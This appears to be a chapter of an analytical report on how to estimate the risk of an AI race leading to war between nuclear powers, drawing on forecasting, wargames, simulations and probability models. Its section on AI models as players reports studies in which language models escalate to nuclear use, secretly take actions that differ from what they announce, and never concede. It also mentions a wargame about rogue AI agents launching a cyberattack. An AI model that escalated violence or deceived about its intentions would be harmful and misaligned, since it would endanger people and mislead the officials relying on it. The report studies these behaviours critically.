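| Wars in 200 years | If the yearly risk is 0.5 per cent | If the yearly risk is 1 per cent |
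|---|---|---|
| None | 37 per cent | 13 per cent |
| One | 37 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Two | 18 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Three or more | 8 per cent | 32 per cent |

If exactly one war occurred, someone who began undecided between the two forecasters should be only 58 per cent confident in the lower rate. Telling the two rates apart reliably would take about 1,800 years of observation. Over that time, the lower rate would produce nine wars on average and the higher rate 18. If the higher rate were correct, a test that chose it whenever there were 15 or more wars would identify it about four times in five.

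The Brier score barely distinguishes between forecasts of events as rare as war. If two wars occurred in 200 years, a forecaster who put the chance of war at 1 per cent every year would score 0.00990, one who put it at 0.5 per cent would score 0.00993, and one who called war impossible would score 0.01000. A logarithmic score would at least rule out the last forecaster, because it gives an infinite penalty for calling an event impossible when it then happens.

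Forecasters can build a record much faster on frequent events that might lead to war, such as naval collisions, export bans or the mobilisation of reserves, than on war itself. With 500 such questions a year, a real difference in skill could show up within months. A good record on these questions is a reason to trust a forecaster's judgement of whether a crisis is getting worse, but a weaker reason to trust their estimate of the chance that it will end in war, because there have been too few wars between nuclear powers for anyone to practise forecasting them.

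## Using experiments, wargames and simulations

No two nuclear powers have yet faced a sudden shift in power driven by AI, so researchers who want to observe how people make decisions in that situation have to create an artificial version of it. They can run laboratory experiments with volunteers, wargames in which former officials respond to a fictional crisis, or simulations in which computer programs replace some or all of the human participants.

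| Method | What the researcher controls | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory game | The payoffs, the information and the shift in power | Whether people react to a change in the rules as a model predicts |
| Wargame | The scenario and the briefings | Options and misreadings that analysts had overlooked |
| Computer simulation | Every rule | What a set of assumptions implies |
| Game between AI models | The scenario, the instructions and the number of repetitions | How particular AI systems behave in a crisis |

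### Laboratory games

Laboratory games, in which subjects play for real money and the experimenter changes one feature at a time, can test a prediction of Powell's model of preventive war. Expecting a longer future can sustain restraint in a repeated arms race, but in Powell's model it makes a declining state more willing to fight. In the earlier example, the rising state's chance of winning jumps from 0.2 to 0.7 and war destroys a fifth of the prize. The declining state prefers war only if it values next year's prize at more than 64 per cent of this year's. An experimenter can reproduce this discounting by ending the game at random after each round. The model predicts peace if the chance of another round is 50 per cent and war if it is 90 per cent.

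Dustin Tingley tested this kind of prediction in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011). Paid subjects repeatedly divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed, and Tingley varied the chance of another round. When another round was more likely, the subjects wasted more of the resource, as the theory predicts. Tingley could set the shift in power himself, which researchers who study past wars cannot do.

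Klaus Abbink and Thomas de Haan studied first strikes in the laboratory in *Trust on the Brink of Armageddon* (2014). Fear and spite are hard to separate in any such experiment, but a researcher can compare a game in which both players can strike with one in which only one can. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of subjects strike a harmless opponent and 35 per cent strike one that could hit them first. Fear would then explain about 25 of the 35 percentage points. In Schelling's game with a threshold of 0.33, the subjects who waited would also have made a mistake, because 35 per cent of their opponents attacked, which is slightly above the threshold.

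Samples can be large enough to make such comparisons convincing. If 20 of 100 pairs fight under one set of rules and 40 of 100 under another, chance alone would produce a gap that wide in only about 2 of every 1,000 experiments. But the 40 per cent rate applies only to that game and those subjects. A subject who strikes by mistake loses a little money, and nobody has to persuade a cabinet or live with the deaths. A modeller can therefore use laboratory results to check the direction of an effect, but should not put the rates of attack into a forecast.

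### Wargames with people

Wargames are closer to the decisions governments face, because players have to interpret a messy situation and invent a response. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises simulate a meeting of the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. The players discuss a crisis and recommend a course of action.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, summarised four runs of the same exercise, each with different participants, about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought an effective response might be almost impossible if a rogue AI was responsible. The models of attribution assume that a defender who identifies the culprit has a useful way to punish it, which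 is doubtful if the culprit is not a state.

In another of these exercises, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that participants who expected AGI to give the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. The bargaining models also predict aggression when a large shift in power is expected. However, the participants brought these beliefs with them, and people who favour force may also be more inclined to believe in a decisive lead. Randomly assigning participants to briefings that describe the lead as either lasting or brief would show whether the belief itself caused the aggression.

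RAND also ran seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026, with former federal officials among the players. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes a scenario in which China exploits American anger about job losses and AI safety, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign attack in time to act. A modeller who represents sabotage as a single visible strike would miss this problem.

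Intelligence Rising is a game about the AI race in which players act for governments and AI companies. Its facilitators write in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) that running it has made them much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. They also observed that players portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, and the companies as less responsible than either. These portrayals reflect the players' views of China and are poor evidence of what China's leaders would do, unless the players happen to reason as those leaders do.

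An AI agent played Beijing in CSIS's *Red Kraken* exercise of 21 July 2026. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations. Members of two US House committees played Washington in a crisis over Taiwan. Each side divided tokens among ten possible targets, such as ports and logistics software, and won a target by having three more tokens there than its opponent. The exercise consisted of one session with three moves. The agent disrupted West Coast ports for about three to five days, then turned to the software and data that the lawmakers had left exposed.

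The rules help to explain why the defence failed. If the defender spreads 30 tokens evenly, three to a target, an attacker that sees this needs only 12 tokens to win any two targets. CSIS concluded that a trained agent could mimic Beijing effectively, but nobody can compare its moves with Chinese decisions in a crisis that has not happened. The exercise could still help Congress find weak points in American logistics. It was not designed to estimate the chance of war, because the lawmakers allocated defences and did not decide whether to fight.

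### Why a few games cannot give a probability

Suppose a researcher plays the same game several times and none ends in war. The table shows the highest chance of war per game that would still produce this result at least 5 per cent of the time.

| Games without a war | Highest plausible rate of war per game |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 per cent |
| 4 | 53 per cent |
| 7 | 35 per cent |
| 300 | 1 per cent |

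Adding players to a game does not solve the problem, because ten people who debate and reach one decision still produce only one outcome, and a forceful player can sway that decision.

RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of simulations, but pooling them would mix different crises with different players. Even 300 runs of one scenario would give only the rate of war once that crisis had begun. If 40 per cent of the games ended in war and the crisis had a 2 per cent chance of occurring in the next decade, the crisis would add 0.8 percentage points to the ten-year risk of war. The 2 per cent has to be estimated from other evidence, and game designers usually choose crises for their danger rather than their likelihood.

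A handful of games is much better at uncovering behaviour that analysts had not considered than at measuring the effect of a change. If players have a 30 per cent chance of misreading a certain signal in each game, the mistake has a 76 per cent chance of appearing at least once in four games. To show that a new briefing raised the rate of attack from 20 to 50 per cent, a researcher would need about 40 games with the old briefing and 40 with the new one.

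### Breakwater and computer simulation

Breakwater is the RAND game closest to the question of preventive war. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes it as a game in its early plays, so players make the decisions rather than a computer program. It simulates an AI race in which the United States or China might attack parts of the other's AI industry, by cyberattack or military force, to gain a lead or stop its rival from reaching AGI first. RAND designed it to study when competitors resort to such attacks, how beliefs about the pace of AI affect their willingness to take risks, and what stabilises the contest.

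Of the beliefs a state holds, its estimate of how soon the rival will reach AGI has the clearest link to the bargaining models, because it determines how long the state thinks it can safely wait. RAND presents the results of the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. Testing a hypothesis about timelines would require new players, repeated games and briefings that differed only in the expected date.

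A computer simulation can repeat a game as often as the researcher likes, but the program needs a rule for every decision. A simple example uses the decision rule for sabotage, with the earlier values for the state's initial belief (0.3), the strike's chance of success (0.4) and the loss avoided (100). The state receives one intelligence report a month, updates its belief and attacks as soon as the rule favours a strike. The rival is harmless in all of these simulated histories.

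| Accuracy of each report | Cost of a strike | Harmless rivals attacked within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 20 | 25 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 30 | 6 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 20 | 11 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 30 | 11 per cent |

When the cost of a strike is set at 30, better intelligence almost doubles the number of mistaken attacks. The state attacks after a single alarming report if its reports are more accurate, whereas with the less accurate ones it waits until it has received two more alarming reports than reassuring ones. Few modellers would guess this from the decision rule, and finding such surprises is the main reason to run a simulation.

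This example is simple enough to check with algebra. In a larger simulation, the modeller would vary each assumption in turn to see which ones change the answer. Such checks can also catch programming errors, but they cannot show that governments follow the rule. A cautious government, for instance, would consider waiting for another report when one would be worth having, but the simulated state never does.

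### AI models as players

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can play a wargame without a researcher writing a rule for every decision. Two early studies tested how models much older than today's would behave. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that these models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

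In Payne's own, more elaborate study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers in seven crisis scenarios. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A random accident occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

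By Payne's count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached the level of strategic nuclear threats. The first figure may be too high because it includes any action at or above the level of tactical use. The ladder places threats of strategic attack above that level, so a model that went straight to such a threat would count as having used a weapon.

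All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation and an accident raised that to all-out war, although some of the paper's footnotes describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's choice. No model selected any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

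GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in scenarios with a deadline. The results below exclude each model's games against itself, except in the last two rows.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won by Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Games won by GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Games won by Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2's median peak on the escalation scale (maximum 1,000) | 175 | 900 |
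| GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 17 per cent | 100 per cent |

The change in wins is weak evidence by itself, because a split at least as uneven would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The change in nuclear escalation is much stronger evidence. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline, a gap that would arise by chance about 3 times in 1,000 if the appearances were independent.

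It is less clear that the deadline caused the change. Payne acknowledges that he built deadlines into particular scenarios, so the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. In GPT-5.2's games, alliance disputes and power transitions mostly had no deadline, while crises such as a threat to its regime's survival mostly had one. The obvious next experiment is to run each scenario both with and without a deadline.

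In theory, deadlines should matter, because a player on the last turn has no future cooperation to protect, and a player about to lose has little reason to hold back. In one game, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack, which an accident turned into all-out war. A rival that had relied on its record of restraint would have been badly wrong. Patell and Guest find the same difficulty in early promises not to abuse an AI lead.

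Payne also reports that models in the power transition games always reasoned about acting before an opportunity passed, and counts this as support for theories of preventive war. But at least one side read in its scenario that the opportunity might not come again. The models were also trained on a great deal of writing about nuclear strategy, so when their logic matches Schelling's, they may be repeating what he wrote.

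The instructions may explain much of the escalation too. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) set up a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries with AI players. The players found ways out of the crisis until one side was given an explicit objective. They ran each case only a few times, so the result is a reason for doubt rather than a refutation. Payne's games also all produced a winner, including those that reached all-out nuclear war. A player trying to win may have less reason to avoid such a war than a leader whose country would be destroyed.

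The outcome also depends on which models play. In the same alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to a strategic nuclear threat, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on far more situations, but with a single decision in each. Its 1,535 scenarios are based on six simple games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment. Across all the scenarios, models failed 39 per cent of the time to choose the action that was best for the two sides together.

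| Model | Best joint action in a prisoner's dilemma | Best joint action in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 per cent | 70 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 per cent | 31 per cent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 per cent | 85 per cent |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Average of 15 models | 47 per cent | 57 per cent |

Game theory predicts more restraint in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma, and Gemini 3 Flash fits this prediction well. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 instead cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player always does better by defecting. A policy that turns an arms race from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game like the stag hunt could therefore have very different effects on the advice that different models give.

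Game theory recommends defecting in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, so the 39 per cent is not a rate of irrational behaviour, and it is not a rate of war either. An AI model wrote and screened the scenarios, although two people who checked a sample of 30 agreed on the type of game in 26. The more useful result for policy is that changes to the games improved outcomes by up to 31 per cent, and adding a mediator worked best.

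Tests like these are cheap to repeat, unlike human wargames. With 10,000 runs, a researcher could measure a model's rate of attack to within about one percentage point. The runs would still cover only one model following one set of instructions, much like interviewing the same person 10,000 times. The model may also become unavailable. Grok 4.1 Fast and another of the 15 models went out of service before Cobben and colleagues could test them again.

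### Leaders and their advisers

The usual objection to all of these games is that the players do not have to live with the consequences. The historical record makes this objection especially strong for AI models. If leaders used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of nuclear crises, the chance of getting through three crises without a nuclear attack would be about 1 in 8,000. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also warns that the taboo against nuclear use may be weaker than it looks, because the record covers only 80 years. His warning about future crises is fair, but it does not make the models good substitutes for past leaders.

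Language models could influence leaders without resembling them. Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring how AI could support human judgement. Suppose a leader acting alone would attack in 5 per cent of serious crises, and an AI adviser recommends attack in 30 per cent. If the leader adopts the adviser's choice in one crisis out of five, the overall rate of attack doubles to 10 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and the hardest to guess is how often the leader would adopt the adviser's choice. Some officials may defer to advice that sounds confident, while others may distrust it and become more cautious.

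Games between AI models cannot measure that influence, because no human is there to accept or reject the advice. A better experiment would give groups of officials the same crisis, randomly assign an AI adviser to some of them, and impose a deadline on half. The deadline matters because a government that tested GPT-5.2 only in Payne's open-ended crises would have seen a cautious adviser, and might then have relied on it in a crisis with only hours to decide.

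## Combining the methods into one assessment

No single method covers the whole path from an AI race to a war. Analysts usually break the path into steps, estimate the probability of each step with whichever method suits it, and multiply the results.

### A three-step estimate

Suppose an analyst wants to know how likely it is that an AI-driven power shift will lead to war between two nuclear-armed states in the next ten years. The ranges below are illustrative.

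| Step | Range | What can inform it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: leaders of either state come to expect a decisive shift | 0.1–0.5 | Measures of AI progress and military adoption; wargames |
| Attack: one state then attacks the other or its AI programme | 0.02–0.3 | Bargaining models; the decision rule for sabotage; past attacks on nuclear sites |
| Escalation: the attack leads to war | 0.05–0.4 | Models of crises; records of past disputes |

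Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.01 per cent, and multiplying the highest gives 6 per cent. If every value in each range is equally likely and the steps are independent, the average is 0.3 × 0.16 × 0.225, or 1.1 per cent. The geometric mean of the lowest and highest results is only 0.24 per cent. The average is the better guide to how much harm to expect, because it gives full weight to the small chance that the risk is high.

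The figures for attack and escalation are conditional probabilities. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) defines a conditional probability as the chance of one event given that another has happened. The range for attack therefore applies only once leaders expect a decisive shift. A forecaster who used the chance of an attack in an ordinary year instead would get an answer that was much too low.

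Baum and colleagues divided the ways a nuclear war could start into 14 scenarios and collected 60 historical incidents that might have started one. They declined to estimate any probabilities because they would have had to guess too much. Historians disagree about how close many of the incidents came to war. For example, some accounts say that a Soviet submarine commander ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis and a fellow officer stopped him, while others say the submarine was never close to firing.

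### When the steps are not independent

The average of 1.1 per cent assumes that the values of the three steps are independent. In practice, hostility between the two states could raise all three. Suppose relations are equally likely to be hostile, with every step at the top of its range, or calm, with every step at the bottom. The average risk is then about 3 per cent, halfway between 6 and 0.01 per cent, although the average value of each step has not changed.

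Correlation can also lower the risk. Sabotage is fairly tempting but rarely escalates, while bombing is unlikely but more prone to escalate. Suppose there is an even chance that the attacker's best option will be sabotage, with a probability of 0.3 for attack and 0.05 for escalation, or bombing, with 0.02 for attack and 0.4 for escalation. If the probability for perception is 0.3 in both cases, the risk is only 0.35 per cent. An analyst who can tell such cases apart should estimate the risk for each and then combine the results, instead of multiplying averages.

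### Finding the input that matters most

A sensitivity analysis measures how much the answer changes when one input changes. This one varies each of the three steps from the bottom to the top of its range while holding the other two at their averages.

| Step that varies | Lowest risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.36 per cent | 1.8 per cent |
| Attack | 0.14 per cent | 2.0 per cent |
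| Escalation | 0.24 per cent | 1.9 per cent |

The chance of attack matters most because its range is proportionally the widest. An analyst with time for more research should therefore study what determines it, such as how vulnerable data centres are and how leaders expect the other side to retaliate.

The step that most needs research may not be the best one to act on. Halving the probability of any one of the three steps halves the risk, so a government should start with whichever is cheapest to halve. A crisis hotline, for example, might do more good than a better estimate of the chance of attack.

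Policymakers often care more about how an action would change the risk than about how high the risk is. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, on the worry that the chance of Russian nuclear use might go "from 5 to 15 per cent". It also describes how, in the Cuban missile crisis, hawks focused on the probability that an action would make the Soviet Union remove its missiles, while doves focused on the probability that it would lead to nuclear war. A useful assessment would give both probabilities for each option.

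A sensitivity analysis tests only the inputs and pathways that the analyst has included. *What Are the Odds* (2018) used Bayes's theorem to combine three pathways to nuclear war and found that the overall probability was quite high, even after a sensitivity analysis. That makes the result more robust to errors in the inputs, but the analysis may not reveal a mistake in how the paper combined the pathways.

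### Comparing the result with a base rate

The United States and China have fought one war in 77 years, a rate that implies a 12 per cent chance of war in ten years. The three-step estimate covers only one route to war, so it can be well below this figure without contradicting it. If the AI route is separate from the others, adding 1.1 per cent raises the total to about 13 per cent, and adding 6 per cent raises it to about 17 per cent. Both estimates have to cover the same length of time and use the same definition of war. A ten-year risk of 1.1 per cent is about 0.11 per cent a year, and comparing that annual figure with a ten-year base rate would make the risk look misleadingly small.

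The three steps also leave out wars with other causes, such as a dispute over Taiwan. If an AI race raised the ordinary ten-year risk of war from 12 to 15 per cent, the increase of three percentage points would be nearly three times the average estimate of the total risk from preventive attack.

### What if AI progress were twice as fast?

Applying the same change to every model shows where they agree. Suppose every advance in AI arrives in half the time and the leader stays the same number of months ahead, while armies, diplomats and construction crews work at their old pace.

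| Model | Effect of faster progress | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Richardson's equations | Same stability | If all reactions speed up equally, the race simply takes half the time |
| Arms race game with private costs | More racing | Larger shift: a one-sided lead is worth more |
| RAND's repeated race | More racing | Less time to respond: restraint fails if cheating can stay hidden for five rounds instead of ten |
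| Powell's preventive war model | More pressure for war | Larger shift each year |
| Decision to sabotage | More attacks | Shorter time to strike |
| Hidden arming | More attacks, then fewer | Shorter time to strike makes each strike less effective |
| First-strike pressure | More pressure for war | Less time to build defences |
| Waiting under uncertainty | Unclear | A shorter period of ambiguity, but fewer chances to resolve it |
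| Historical base rates | No change | The record contains no comparable shift |

The figure for the race modelled by Abraham and colleagues assumes that the chance of AGI failing to arrive in each round falls from 0.9 to 0.8. In the earlier example of Powell's model, each state valued next year at 0.9 of this year, and a shift spread over ten years reached only 0.3 times the bargaining surplus. If the same shift took five years, it would reach 0.9 times the surplus, just below the level that causes war. Doubling the speed again would push it past that level.

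The decision to sabotage can change more abruptly. In the earlier example of waiting a month for better intelligence, striking now was worth 4. If the chance of success falls from 0.4 to 0.33 during that month, waiting is worth 7.8, so the state waits. If progress is twice as fast and the chance falls to 0.26, waiting is worth 3.6 and the state strikes at once.

Defences cause trouble because they take a fixed time to build. A country that needs three years to protect its missile launchers is safe from a targeting breakthrough that is four years away. If the breakthrough comes in two years, the country is exposed for a year.

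Most rows of the table point towards more danger, but they are not independent, because several of the models assume that AI gives its owner usable power as soon as it exists. If armed forces adopt AI slowly, faster progress may hardly change the balance. With a six-month lead, doubling the pace of progress raises the leader's chance of winning a war from 50 to 70 per cent if conversion is fast, but only from 34 to 38 per cent if conversion is medium.

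Modest effects can still compound. If faster progress raised each of the three steps by a quarter, the average risk would almost double, from 1.1 to 2.1 per cent.

### Kreps and Brundage on speed

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage draw opposite conclusions about the speed of the race to AGI in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states cannot tell what their rivals can do. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were uncertain about each other and this contributed to repeated crises. A faster and more transparent race would shorten this period. She also expects AGI to help governments simulate crises and foresee how a rival might interpret their actions.

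Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous. Cold War leaders had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction, hold talks between their armed forces and agree on confidence-building measures. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, and leaders might believe they had very little time before a point of no return. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate before people can intervene.

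Suppose, for illustration, that the ambiguous period lasts ten years and carries a 0.2 per cent risk of war each year, or 2 per cent in total. Doubling the pace of the race halves the period, which cuts the total to 1 per cent if the yearly risk stays the same. If the faster pace raises the yearly risk to 0.5 per cent, the total rises to 2.5 per cent. Kreps is right about this period only if doubling the pace less than doubles the yearly risk.

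Kreps's argument depends on three further assumptions. The first is that key governments and companies can observe signs of progress such as test results and the scale of training. Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides it, and that China might prefer secrecy. If racing makes states more secretive, development would speed up without making each state's progress clearer to the others.

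Kreps also assumes that ambiguity encourages attack. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out that uncertainty about how large or close the danger is could strengthen pressure for preventive action but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks. Clear evidence, such as the visible self-improvement that worries Rendall and colleagues, would remove that reason for caution.

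Kreps places full AGI 15 to 30 years away, but Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect it within a decade. If the shorter estimate is right, acceleration would remove fewer years of ambiguity, and there would be less time to build the monitoring Kreps relies on. Brundage notes that past arms control agreements took years to negotiate and carry out.

The danger may also continue after AGI arrives. If a state with a monopoly on AGI is the more likely attacker, as Burdette and Demelash concluded, a shorter wait for AGI could simply make the more dangerous period start sooner.

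Brundage's case has weaknesses too, since much of his evidence concerns companies that rush safety tests, which is more relevant to accidents than to a government's decision to attack. But others support his central point about time. *Against racing to AGI* warns that a race leaves less time to calm crises and reach agreements. Fearon, who doubts that AGI would undo nuclear deterrence, still finds it plausible that shorter timelines would increase the risk of panicked responses. Predd and colleagues found that participants in RAND's exercises gave different advice depending on how much time they thought they had.

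Brundage therefore has the stronger argument about an unmanaged race between rivals that distrust each other. Kreps makes a good case for transparency, but governments could be transparent without speeding up.

### When to average the models

Averaging makes sense when several models estimate the same quantity and the analyst cannot tell which is right. The weights should reflect how likely each model is to be correct, and models that share an assumption should not count as separate evidence. If one model puts the risk at 1 per cent and another at 3 per cent, and they seem equally credible, 2 per cent is a reasonable forecast.

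Reporting the models separately is better than averaging them when they disagree about a fact that someone could investigate. Suppose the risk is 0.2 per cent if nuclear deterrents survive advances in AI and 6 per cent if they do not, and the analyst is 80 per cent sure that they will survive. The weighted average is about 1.4 per cent, which describes neither situation. Reporting only that figure also hides the most useful advice, which is to find out whether the deterrents are vulnerable and protect them.

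Averages can be even more misleading about the effect of a policy. If one model predicts that faster progress would cut the risk from 2 to 1 per cent and another predicts a rise to 3 per cent, their average shows no effect, although both models predict a large one.

Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* recommends considering a range of scenarios and reducing the rewards of using nuclear weapons. Policies that help in most scenarios depend less on the weight given to each one. Building the kind of resilience Frelinger and Mueller propose is one example, although partial protection can increase attacks in the hidden arming game.

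### Checking someone else's model

A model's payoffs can already contain its conclusion, so they are the first thing to check. Tan argues that higher costs deter a first strike in a nuclear standoff but do not deter states from deploying AGI, because the state that comes second cannot retaliate. This inability to retaliate is an assumption, and Fearon's argument gives good reason to doubt it for a nuclear-armed state. In the earlier example with D at 100, leading is worth −12 and following is worth −20. If an attack by the follower would lower the leader's payoff by another 100, a chance of just over 8 per cent of such an attack would make following the better choice.

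The moves a model allows affect its predictions as much as the payoffs do. A model cannot predict war unless someone can attack, and it will predict war too often if nobody can make concessions. In the two-year example of preventive war, the declining state expected 1.3 from fighting. When its later chance of winning was 0.5, it accepted peace because concessions made peace worth 1.4. Without concessions in the first year, it would keep only its existing share of 0.6, peace would be worth 1.0, and it would attack.

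Companies build AI, but models of an AI race often treat each state as a single actor. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* instead models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, dividing a fixed total of resources among more firms increases both total speed and the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe once it arrives. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

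A model with one player per country cannot represent this choice, and it assumes that a government can carry out its decisions. If a country has three leading companies and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of obeying an order to pause, the chance that all three obey is 51 per cent. If any of them disobeys, the rival could think the government broke its promise, even though the government meant to keep it.

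Modellers should also state what observations would count against their model. Brundage pointed out in 2025 that outside experts had days or weeks to test new AI systems, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. His claim that competition leads to corner-cutting would look weaker if AI progress sped up while testing periods grew longer. Kreps's argument would also look weaker if rival governments became able to see each other's progress more clearly and grew more willing to attack.

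An analyst can test the three-step estimate in a similar way. Suppose the analyst thinks the chance of attack, once leaders expect a decisive shift, is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.3. If five such episodes passed without an attack, the analyst should be 84 per cent confident in the lower figure. Leaders' private fears would be hard to count, so the analyst would have to decide in advance what evidence would show that leaders had expected a decisive shift.
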